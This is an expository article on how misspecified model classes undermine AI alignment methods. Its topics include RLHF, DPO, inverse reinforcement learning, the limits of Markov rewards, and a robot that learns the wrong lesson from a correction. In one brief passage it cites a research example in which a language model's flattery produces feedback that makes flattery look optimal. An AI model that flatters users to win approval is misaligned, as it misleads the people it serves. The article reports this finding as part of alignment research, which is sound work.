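# How a Model Class Can Fail to Contain the Intended Behaviour: Kinds of Misspecification in AI Alignment

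## What it means for the intended behaviour to lie outside the model class

A model class is the set of candidate models from which a machine-learning algorithm can choose. A designer fixes this set before training, usually by settling the architecture of a neural network and leaving its numerical weights open, and the algorithm then looks for the candidate that fits the data best. The class is misspecified when no member matches the truth that training should capture. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) traces the statistical study of misspecification to the early 1960s. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, that truth concerns what people want, how they judge, or how an expert acts. If every candidate gets this wrong, more data and better optimisation only help the algorithm locate the best of the wrong candidates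 more precisely.

### What training selects

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that passes through a series of states and takes an action in each. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount rate makes later rewards count for less. A language model is a policy in this sense. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

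For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good reward function by hand, so designers try to get the missing information from people. Behaviour cloning does this by training a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions. From a class $\Pi$, it selects the policy $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, where $a_i$ is the expert's action in state $s_i$. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction, the first stage of training a language model, is a special case of behaviour cloning.

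Inverse reinforcement learning goes behind the actions and infers a reward function that would explain them. For that it needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. The simplest one assumes that people act optimally. A common alternative, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a form of noisy optimality, is Boltzmann rationality:

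$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

Large language models mostly learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into rewards by assuming that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward:

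$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of one unit of reward means that the better response wins 73% of the time; a lead of two units, 88%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the formula in two stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. The first stage fits a reward model $r_\phi$, itself a neural network, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. The second optimises a policy against that reward model:

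$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$.

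Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges that closed form to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. This trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### A straight line through a curve

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give a compact definition of misspecification. If $Q$ is the true process and $Q_\theta$ ranges over the class, the class is misspecified when for some action $a$

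$$\min_{\theta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big) > 0$$

In words: even the closest candidate stays some distance from the truth.

Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, illustrates the consequences with a line fitted to a quadratic, and a version small enough to work by hand goes as follows. The truth is $y = x^2$. The class contains only lines through the origin, $y = ax$. All observations fall at $x = 1$, where $y = 1$, or at $x = 2$, where $y = 4$. If a share $p$ of them falls at $x = 1$, least squares minimises $p(1-a)^2 + (1-p)(4-2a)^2$, and the answer is

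$$a = \frac{8-7p}{4-3p}$$

When the two points are equally common, $a = 1.8$. If $x = 1$ is nine times as common, $a$ drops to about 1.31. At $x = 3$ the two lines predict 5.4 and 3.9, but the true value is 9. A million more observations at the same two points, in the same proportions, would not change either slope. Checking the fit to the data does not reveal the problem either, since the second line has the smaller average squared error on its own data (0.28 against 0.40) but is further off at $x = 3$.

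The fitted slope changes with the location of the data only because the true relationship is curved. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) states the general result that the least-squares slope depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true response is nonlinear. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, show how this misleads in practice. Suppose income rises with education along the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find different slopes and may conclude that education pays men and women differently. Similarly, a learner that infers what people value can mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in values.

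The fitted value of $a$ also depends on the error measure. Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error gives $a = 2$ when the points are equally common and $a = 1$ with the nine-to-one mixture. If the truth were a line in the class, minimising either error would recover it. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) make this point for economics in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*. They argue that under misspecification, different estimators estimate different quantities, rather than estimating the same quantity more or less well.

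When an agent gathers its own data, its policy determines which observations it collects, the observations determine which wrong model fits best, and that model determines the policy. Xu and colleagues, borrowing an equilibrium concept from economic theory, argue that a system can settle into a state where the policy and the wrong model sustain each other. In their example, a language model's flattery produces feedback that makes flattery look like the best policy.

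### Noise, ambiguity and bad generalisation

Three other sources of error can look like misspecification, and the same toy problem shows how they differ from it. The first is noise. Berk and colleagues split the gap between an observation and the fitted line into the scatter of observations around the true curve and the distance between that curve and the line. More data averages out the scatter but does not remove the distance between the curve and the line.

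Ambiguity arises when several candidates fit equally well. Widening the class to cubics through the origin adds $x^2$, but also $x^2 + k\,x(x-1)(x-2)$ for every number $k$. All of these pass through both data points, and at $x = 3$ they predict $9 + 6k$, which can be any number. One observation at $x = 3$ determines $k$. With the same observation added, the class of lines still fails, because least squares over the three points returns $a \approx 2.57$, which misses all of them. Some ambiguity is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards which differ only by an amount depending on the prompt yield the same preferences and the same best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning has both ambiguity and misspecification, and Skalse and Abate treat them as separate difficulties.

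Bad generalisation can also happen in a class that contains the target. Training may pick a member with $k = 1$ when the target has $k = 0$. A reader of Steinhardt's essay gave the example of a classifier from a well-specified class that does well on ordinary inputs but badly on inputs an adversary has slightly altered. The remedy is richer data or a better rule for choosing among members of the class.

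"Reward misspecification" also commonly refers to stating preferences inaccurately when they could have been stated better. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses the term this way for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The problem is different when the model class is deficient, because the learner then has no model that captures the intended behaviour.

In the toy problem, adding an $x^2$ term fixes the misspecification, and two observations then suffice. Another reader of Steinhardt's essay argued that this works in general, because a capable enough learner would keep trying other kinds of curve until one fitted. That may be right for much of physics, but it is harder to believe for people. As Skalse and Abate observe, a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural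 psychology. A larger class also brings more ambiguity along with its accuracy, as the cubics did. *Models as Approximations II* treats perfect specification as an ideal that is never met in reality, where there are only degrees of misspecification. If so, it is useful to know how much harm a given degree of misspecification does under a particular training method.

### How fast the harm grows

The mismatch $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the truth to the nearest member of the class. In the best case, the loss is at most $C\varepsilon$ for some modest constant $C$, so halving the mismatch halves the bound on the loss. Graceful degradation means that the loss stays small when the mismatch is small, with no sudden jump and no large multiplier.

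In other settings, the loss is still roughly proportional to the mismatch, but the multiplier grows with the size of the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can behave this way. They use the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences. Even when some policy in the class lies within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, training can return one whose distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the horizon, the number of tokens in a sequence. Ignoring constants, a mismatch of 0.001 can become 0.5 over 500 tokens. This amplification does not occur when the expert lies in the class. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) cites results in which the error of a linear approximation at a single point grows as $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and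 shows that extra structure in the problem can reduce the growth to logarithmic.

In the worst case, an arbitrarily small mismatch causes a large loss. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this can happen in inverse reinforcement learning. If the algorithm assumes a discount rate that differs at all from the demonstrator's, the reward it infers can be almost unrelated to the true one.

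Which shape a method shows depends partly on how the mismatch is measured. Next-token prediction avoids the factor $H$ if the class is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small. Choosing a measure takes even more care for rewards, because Euclidean distance can be a poor guide to how reward functions rank policies. Doubling a reward function changes no decision, yet it can move the function a long way. A tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) addresses objectives with the KL penalty of RLHF, using a definition of mismatch that suits the penalty, but its algorithms must be given the size of the mismatch in advance.

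### Guarantees without a true candidate

Most theorems about learning assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the target lies in the class. An agnostic guarantee drops the assumption and compares the learner with the best candidate available. For a learned policy $\hat\pi$, an expert $\pi^{*}$ and a distance $D$ it has the form

$$D(\hat\pi, \pi^{*}) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D(\pi, \pi^{*}) + \varepsilon_n$$

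The last term is statistical error, which shrinks to zero as the number of examples $n$ grows. The middle term comes from the choice of model class, and more data does not reduce it. If $C = 1$, the learner eventually does as well as the best candidate in the class. If $C$ grows with the horizon, the guarantee allows the multiplied loss just described, and where there is a jump, no finite $C$ is large enough.

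Such guarantees are hardest to get when the learner acts as well as predicts. In a bandit problem, the simplest case, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only how that one turned out. A small average error is often enough for prediction. But a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, and an estimate that is wrong for only a few options may be wrong for that one, so the error has to be small for every option. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, lists agnostic learning among the frontier problems in full reinforcement learning. For the classes it discusses, known algorithms incur a penalty for misspecification that more data does not remove. When the learner works from a fixed dataset, current theory can bound the effect of a wrong class or the effect of patchy data, but not yet both at once.

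In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain that this matters for alignment because realizability requires a learner more expressive than its environment, which is not possible when the environment contains people, or other AI systems of similar power. The problem arises even between two players of a known game. Each assumes that the other's strategy comes from some class, but the strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, in which case at least one player faces an opponent the class does not contain. Agnostic guarantees are the standard response, and Kosoy and Pathak describe their limits. In supervised learning, finding the best candidate can be computationally intractable even where the realizable version is easy. In bandits with no assumptions about the rewards, the regret (the learner's total shortfall against the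 best policy in the class) grows with the square root of the number of policies, and for infinite classes there are impossibility results.

Kosoy and Pathak's alternative is to allow hypotheses that describe outcomes only partly. In the toy problem no line is true, but the statement "for $x \ge 1$, $y$ is at least $x$" is true, and a learner could hold it without knowing the curve. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis allows a set of possible outcome distributions for each arm, and an adversary chooses among them. Regret compares the learner's result with the best worst-case result that someone who knew the true hypothesis could secure. For a linear version of the problem, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm, which they call a small step. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Several slight generalisations are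 already NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm. The benchmark is also weaker than the agnostic one, since a loose hypothesis guarantees little (at $x = 3$, only that $y$ is at least 3). The approach still requires some hypothesis in the class to be true.

### Values that no dataset records

The alignment discussion of misspecification owes much to a 2017 essay by Steinhardt and Evans, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Stuart Russell and others had proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn human values. The essay raises the concern that values are latent variables, which appear in the model but which nobody observes. Training rewards a model for predicting actions. If the model is well specified, predicting actions well means inferring the correct values, unless different values predict the same actions, but if it is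 misspecified, training selects whichever values give the best predictions, even if they are wrong. For example, if someone walks to a cafe without knowing it has closed, a model that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that they wanted a walk.

A second example shows why predictive accuracy does not expose such errors. A person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. The true theory can reach 100%, but only if it also gets right how the tasks lead to the goal. If it is wrong on more than one day in a hundred, it predicts less accurately than the false theory, and a method that selects for accuracy infers the wrong values. The longer the plan, the lower the error rate at which this happens. For a plan of a thousand days, one error in five hundred would be enough.

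Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this, and that how someone studies reveals why they are studying. They call the objection reasonable, but reply that in language modelling, models that ignored the tree structure of sentences predicted the next word better than models that included it. This example predates today's large language models, but it still shows that a model closer to the truth can predict less well.

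Steinhardt proposed judging a model by its predictions across many counterfactual situations as well as the one that produced the data. This handles the boring task, because the true theory predicts that the person would take a short-cut to the goal if offered one. It does not handle the case of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps from denial or because he expects to relapse anyway. The false theory that Bob values smoking still predicts well across a wide range of counterfactuals. Steinhardt and Evans count this as a deeper kind of misspecification, although by the definitions above it looks like ambiguity, since two theories fit the same behaviour. Their classification seems fair for standard algorithms, because a class in which people act on their values up to random noise cannot represent someone who reliably does what he does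 not value. They mention choices made after long reflection as a possibly better guide to values, but leave open how to build a safe algorithm on them.

In Bob's case the mismatch is in the model of the human, but it can also occur elsewhere. It can be in the reward, if the available reward functions leave out something people care about or if no reward function expresses the task. It can be in the information available, if evaluators see only part of what a system did or an imitator lacks something the expert knew. Pooling people can create a mismatch that no single person's data would show, because one reward function fitted to many annotators cannot represent their disagreements. Finally, the policy network may be too small to represent the intended behaviour, even with a perfect reward or a perfect set of demonstrations.

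## Tasks that no reward function on states and actions can express

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a designer can express any task as a reward function. Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. Most algorithms also require the reward to be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. The model class is then the set of Markov reward functions, which cannot express some tasks.

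### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward function to convey it to a learning agent. They let the designer state the task in one of three forms:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** On the strict reading, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest value and all others must fall short. On a looser reading, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
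- **An ordering of policies.** In a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, a designer may want idling at the start to rank above walking into the fire. Naming the best policy does not convey that.
- **An ordering of trajectories**, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. An example is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the subgoal in under twenty".

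Their main theorem is that, for each form of task, some environment has tasks that no Markov reward can express. A designer who only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal can assign a reward of 1 to that policy's action in each state and 0 to any other action. A task may be impossible to express when it compares policies or accepts several of them.

### A two-state proof

An agent alternates between two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, whatever it does. In each state it can take action $a_1$ or $a_2$. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the policy that takes $a_i$ in $s_0$ and $a_j$ in $s_1$. The task is to act differently in the two states, so $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are acceptable and $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are not.

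The agent's actions do not affect where it goes, so the value of a policy is a sum of one term per state:

$$V(\pi_{ij}) = w_0 R(s_0,a_i) + w_1 R(s_1,a_j)$$

The weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ count the visits to each state, with later visits discounted. For a discount rate of 0.9 they are about 5.26 and 4.74. Adding up the values of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four possible terms once, and so does adding up the values of the two unacceptable ones:

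$$V(\pi_{12}) + V(\pi_{21}) = V(\pi_{11}) + V(\pi_{22})$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward function can express the task, even on the looser reading. Changing the discount rate only changes the weights.

Abel and colleagues show that changing how the agent moves between the states does not help either. Under a standard theorem, an agent can improve any suboptimal policy by changing its action in a single state. A designer can therefore express a set of acceptable policies only if single-state changes lead from any member to any other without leaving the set. Getting from $\pi_{12}$ to $\pi_{21}$ takes two changes, and making them in either order passes through an unacceptable policy.

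A learner that fits a Markov reward to human comparisons still returns a reward for this task. Suppose people compare an acceptable policy with an unacceptable one and always prefer the acceptable one, and the learner fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices. Let $x$ be the advantage in total value of $a_1$ over $a_2$ in $s_0$, and $y$ the same advantage in $s_1$. If the four possible pairings are equally common, the best fit is $x = y = 0$, which gives all four policies the same value. Now suppose that the unacceptable policy is $\pi_{22}$ in 90% of comparisons and $\pi_{11}$ in the other 10%, and that each is compared equally often with the two acceptable policies. The best fit is then $\sigma(x) = \sigma(y) = 0.9$, or $x = y \approx 2.2$. Relative to $\pi_{22}$, each acceptable policy has a value of 2.2 and $\pi_{11}$ has a value of 4.4. An agent that maximises this reward therefore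 always takes $a_1$, which is unacceptable, even though the reward ranks 90% of the comparisons correctly.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either builds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For each policy, it computes the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program then looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If the widest margin is zero, no reward expresses the task. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with policies outside the set that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state.

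The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it needs a complete model of the environment, and the task description can be very long. A full ordering of the deterministic policies for ten states and four actions has more than a million entries. The algorithm also requires that the designer be free to use any real number as a reward. When Abel and colleagues allow only rewards of 0 and 1, the ordering version of the problem becomes NP-hard.

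They used the algorithm to estimate how often a randomly chosen set of policies is expressible. The typical environment had four states, three actions and random transitions, and they drew 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the looser reading than under the strict one, and the expressible share fell as the sets grew and as the policies in a set became less alike.

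The two-state world has 15 non-empty sets of policies, of which Markov rewards can express nine on the strict reading and 13 on the looser one. The two sets they cannot express on either reading are "act differently" and "act the same". With $n$ states, two actions and no influence on movement, the strict reading admits $3^n$ of the $2^{2^n}-1$ sets, which is 27 of 255 for three states and 81 of 65,535 for four. These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem, because most sets of policies correspond to nothing anyone would want. But some inexpressible tasks are easy to describe, such as Abel and colleagues' example of always walking in the same direction, whichever that is, on a grid where the state includes only the agent's position.

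### What the reward hypothesis assumes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, characterise the goals that Markov rewards can express. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward matches the preference, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

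1. Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, so it cannot reverse the preference.

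The first four are the classical von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for expected utility. The two-state task violates the fifth, because $a_2$ is the better second action after $a_1$ but the worse one after $a_2$.

Other goals break the earlier axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that completeness rules out goals that involve incomparable values. Transitivity fails for groups whose majority preferences run in cycles. A limit on an average breaks independence. Suppose a company wants the highest expected profit, provided that its expected safety margin is not negative. Plan A has profit 1 and margin 0. Plan B has profit 5 but margin −1, which is not allowed, so A is better. Plan C has profit 0 and margin 1. A half-and-half mixture of B and C has profit 2.5 and margin 0, which is allowed, so it is better than the same mixture of A and C, which has profit 0.5.

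In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three families of tasks that designers might want. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and the reward must also be right about the policies that training does find. A reward that fails this demanding standard may still make the right policy optimal.

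The first family of tasks combines several reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express such a task only if the task is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out maximising the lowest-scoring reward, maximising the number of rewards that reach a threshold, and maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another.

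Risk-averse tasks are the second family. Someone may prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount rates of at least 0.5, any two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories alike have linearly related totals, which rules out the usual risk-averse functions because they are curved. A designer can get round this in some environments, such as a tree in which only one path leads to each state, because the state then determines how much reward the agent has already collected. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

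Their third family, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does, as in "always be able to return to the start". In any known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and write a Markov reward accordingly. But no single reward works in every environment unless the task's dependence on the environment is vacuous. Abel and colleagues found a similar problem for ordinary tasks. If $a_1$ means "stay" in one environment and "switch" in another, a task can be expressible in each even though no single reward on states expresses it in both.

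### Priorities that no exchange rate captures

Some people would put safety ahead of every other goal, so that no amount of convenience makes up for any increase in the chance of disaster. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this as an axiom called Safety First. It says that if one option carries any chance of the unsafe outcome and another carries none, the second is better, whatever else they offer. This contradicts continuity. If safe option A is better than safe option B, a gamble between A and disaster is worse than B when there is any chance of disaster and better than B when there is none, so it is never exactly as good as B.

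If continuity still holds among the safe options, and completeness, transitivity and independence hold throughout, a reward with two components represents the preference. The first component measures the probability of staying safe and the second measures everything else. The comparison is lexicographic, so the second component matters only when the first is tied. To extend this to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events do not affect preferences about the future. With suitable discounting, these problems, like ordinary ones, have a policy without randomness or memory that is optimal from every starting state. Some problems with constraints on averages have no such policy.

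A scalar reward can come close to a strict priority by subtracting a large penalty $M$ for disaster. Let $p$ be a policy's probability of disaster, and let $B$ be the largest possible difference between policies in expected ordinary reward. The policy $\pi_M$ that does best under the penalty scores at least as well as the lexicographic optimum $\pi_L$, and rearranging that inequality gives

$$p(\pi_M) - p(\pi_L) \;\le\; \frac{B}{M}$$

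Doubling the penalty $M$ halves the bound on the extra risk of disaster. If $B = 1$ and $M$ is a million, maximizing the scalar reward adds at most a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. In a fixed environment with finitely many deterministic policies, maximizing it yields a lexicographically optimal policy if $M$ is large enough.

A large penalty also magnifies errors. If a learner misjudges a policy's risk by 0.001, that policy's score shifts by 1,000. The lexicographic rule is even more sensitive. Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so an arbitrarily small error in the first component can decide the choice regardless of the second. One earlier algorithm that Shakerinava and colleagues cite allows some slack in each objective, which makes it more practical but weakens the priority of one objective over the next. They also say that goals that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in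 practice.

### Putting history into the state

One could object that the Markov restriction is artificial, because if a task depends on the past, the designer can make the past part of the state. In the two-state task, the designer only needs to record the previous action and give a reward of 1 whenever the current action differs from it. This doubles the number of states from two to four, and the optimal behaviour is then exactly to alternate.

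A reward that depends on the whole history so far can express any preference that satisfies the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that each step can earn the change in utility it brings about. This makes the fifth axiom unnecessary, but the other four are still required, so such a reward still cannot express constraints on averages, strict priorities or incomparable goals. Modal tasks also remain a problem, because a record of what happened does not show what else could have happened.

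The more of the past a task's reward must take into account, the harder that reward is to learn from and compute. With ten states and four actions, there are $40^{10}$, or about $10^{16}$, possible histories of ten steps. A learner that estimates the value of each history separately would need data on each. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of histories as one reason for studying Markov rewards, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute a reward that requires complete memory.

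Adding a short summary of the past to the state is often enough to express such tasks. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that discounts the pleasure of play steeply and the benefits of work slightly. It values playing forever at 1.00, working forever at 3.00, and playing today then working from tomorrow at 3.20. The next day it faces the same choice, so it plays again, and because it does this every day it ends up with 1.00. Under Pitis's axioms, no Markov reward can consistently combine objectives with different discount rates, but adding one parameter per objective solves the problem. For risk-sensitive goals, the running total of reward can be enough. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a policy based only on the current state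 and this total can reproduce the distribution of outcomes of any policy with full memory. But the total is a real number, so a learner has to generalise across its values.

*Reward Machines* (2020) keeps the summary in a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. In one example, an agent earns a reward for completing an errand at an office only if it breaks no decorations on the way. Finite automata can express any dependence on history that a finite set of regular expressions describes, and an automaton with $k$ internal states multiplies the size of the state space by at most $k$. Someone still has to know which parts of the history to remember. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), an agent should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. Until the agent learns to track such requests, the same delivery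 seems to earn a reward at some times and not at others. Earlier methods for adding this kind of memory needed complete knowledge of the environment and the reward, so the paper develops algorithms that learn what to track from experience.

A language model's state already contains the history, so a reward for a whole response can depend on everything in it, and the fifth axiom is not an obstacle. But almost no long text occurs twice, so the reward model has to generalise from other texts. The reward is also still a single number, so it has the same difficulty expressing strict priorities and constraints on averages.

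### What the alternatives do when the task still does not fit

Replacing the single reward with several enlarges the model class. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the two-state task with two rewards and a minimum total for each. Action $a_1$ has rewards $(0, 0)$ and action $a_2$ has rewards $(1, -1)$. With a discount rate of 0.9, the totals must be at least 2 and −8. Taking $a_2$ in just one of the states gives totals of about 5 and −5, which meet both minimums. Always taking it gives 10 and −10, which misses the second minimum, and never taking it gives 0 and 0, which misses the first.

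Miura proves that enough rewards can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy visits states and takes actions with the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. The construction may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and it can fail if policies may randomise. An agent that tosses a coin in each state takes every action as often as an even mixture of $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$. Its totals are 5 and −5, so it meets both minimums, although it acts the same way in two successive states half the time. Adding more Markov rewards with minimums would not exclude it, because it meets every minimum that both acceptable policies meet.

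Constraints, penalties and lexicographic rewards behave differently when no policy is completely safe. A constraint that allows no risk then has no solution unless the designer adds a fallback. A constraint that allows some risk lets the agent take that full amount. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a path that cuts through a dangerous region because the detour is longer. A penalty can produce the same path. A lexicographic reward always selects the policy with the lowest available risk, but that policy may achieve almost nothing else.

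*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing a single objective with many separate requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss. The basic aim of the framework, called Aligned-PAC learning, is to minimise the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from a larger population. A self-driving car, for example, might have one requirement for imitating human drivers on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in dangerous situations. Once the car meets the imitation requirement, driving still more like a human does not improve the result, so it cannot compensate for collisions. This aim resembles the threshold-counting objective that Skalse and Abate showed cannot be expressed as a single Markov reward. The losses can depend on a system's whole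 behaviour, so "act differently in the two states" can be one of the requirements.

The framework includes a test for a finished system. If losses lie between 0 and 1, an evaluator can draw 120 requirements at random, check each on 35 fresh examples and accept the system only if it passes them all. A system that violates more than 5% of the population of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. The guarantee holds even if no system could meet all the requirements.

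The training method assumes realizability. It repeatedly trains a model on a weighted average of the losses, raising the weight of the requirements that the model does worst on. The final system picks one of the trained models at random for each episode. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that this system meets every training requirement if each round of training comes close enough to the best weighted average and some model in the class meets almost all requirements with room to spare. The second condition is a form of realizability. Without it, the same proof still gives an agnostic guarantee that the system's largest violation is close to the smallest that any random mixture of models in the class can achieve. This guarantee limits the size of the violations but not their number. For example, if two requirements out of a hundred conflict, so that every mixture misses at least one of them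 by 0.1, the guarantee permits a system that misses all hundred by 0.1.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner must train on before it succeeds on unseen ones, and how to choose a population of requirements that reflects what people want. They suggest that an AI system could generate the requirements, but warn that this system might miss the same things as the one being trained. If the population leaves out something people care about, neither training nor testing can reveal the omission, however many requirements the designer draws.

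## A robot corrected about something its reward leaves out

A person's correction can reveal an omission like this, but only if the system can detect that its model does not explain the correction. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, using a seven-jointed robot arm that carries cups around a kitchen. In their main example, a woman wants the arm to keep further from her body and pushes it away. The arm's reward has a term for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. Her push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, so the arm learns to stay close to the table.

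### How the arm learns from people

The arm's reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number that the robot can compute for a whole trajectory $\xi$, such as the total distance from the table along the way. With features $\Phi_i$ and weights $\theta_i$, the reward is

$$R_\theta(\xi) = -\sum_i \theta_i\, \Phi_i(\xi)$$

The minus sign appears because the features count as costs. The designer chooses the features and learning adjusts only the weights, so the model class contains every weighting of the listed features. It doesn't contain a preference about distance from people, because that distance is not a listed feature.

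When a person guides the arm through a whole trajectory, the robot can update its beliefs about the weights with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta R_\theta(\xi)\big)}{\sum_{\bar\xi}\exp\big(\beta R_\theta(\bar\xi)\big)}$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the probability of the weights $\theta$ before the demonstration, and the fraction is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole trajectories. Weights gain probability if they would have made the person's trajectory a likely choice.

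A push contains less information than a full demonstration. The robot first bends its planned trajectory $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push, which gives a new trajectory $\xi_H$. It then changes each weight according to how much the bending changed that feature, with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

If bending the trajectory lowers its total distance from the table by 0.2, the weight on that distance goes up by $0.2\alpha$, whatever the person had in mind.

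### A choice that no hypothesis explains

Keeping a full probability distribution over the weights does not prevent this error. Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses only with one another, and their probabilities always add up to one. If the evidence fits all of them badly, the probability moves to whichever fits least badly.

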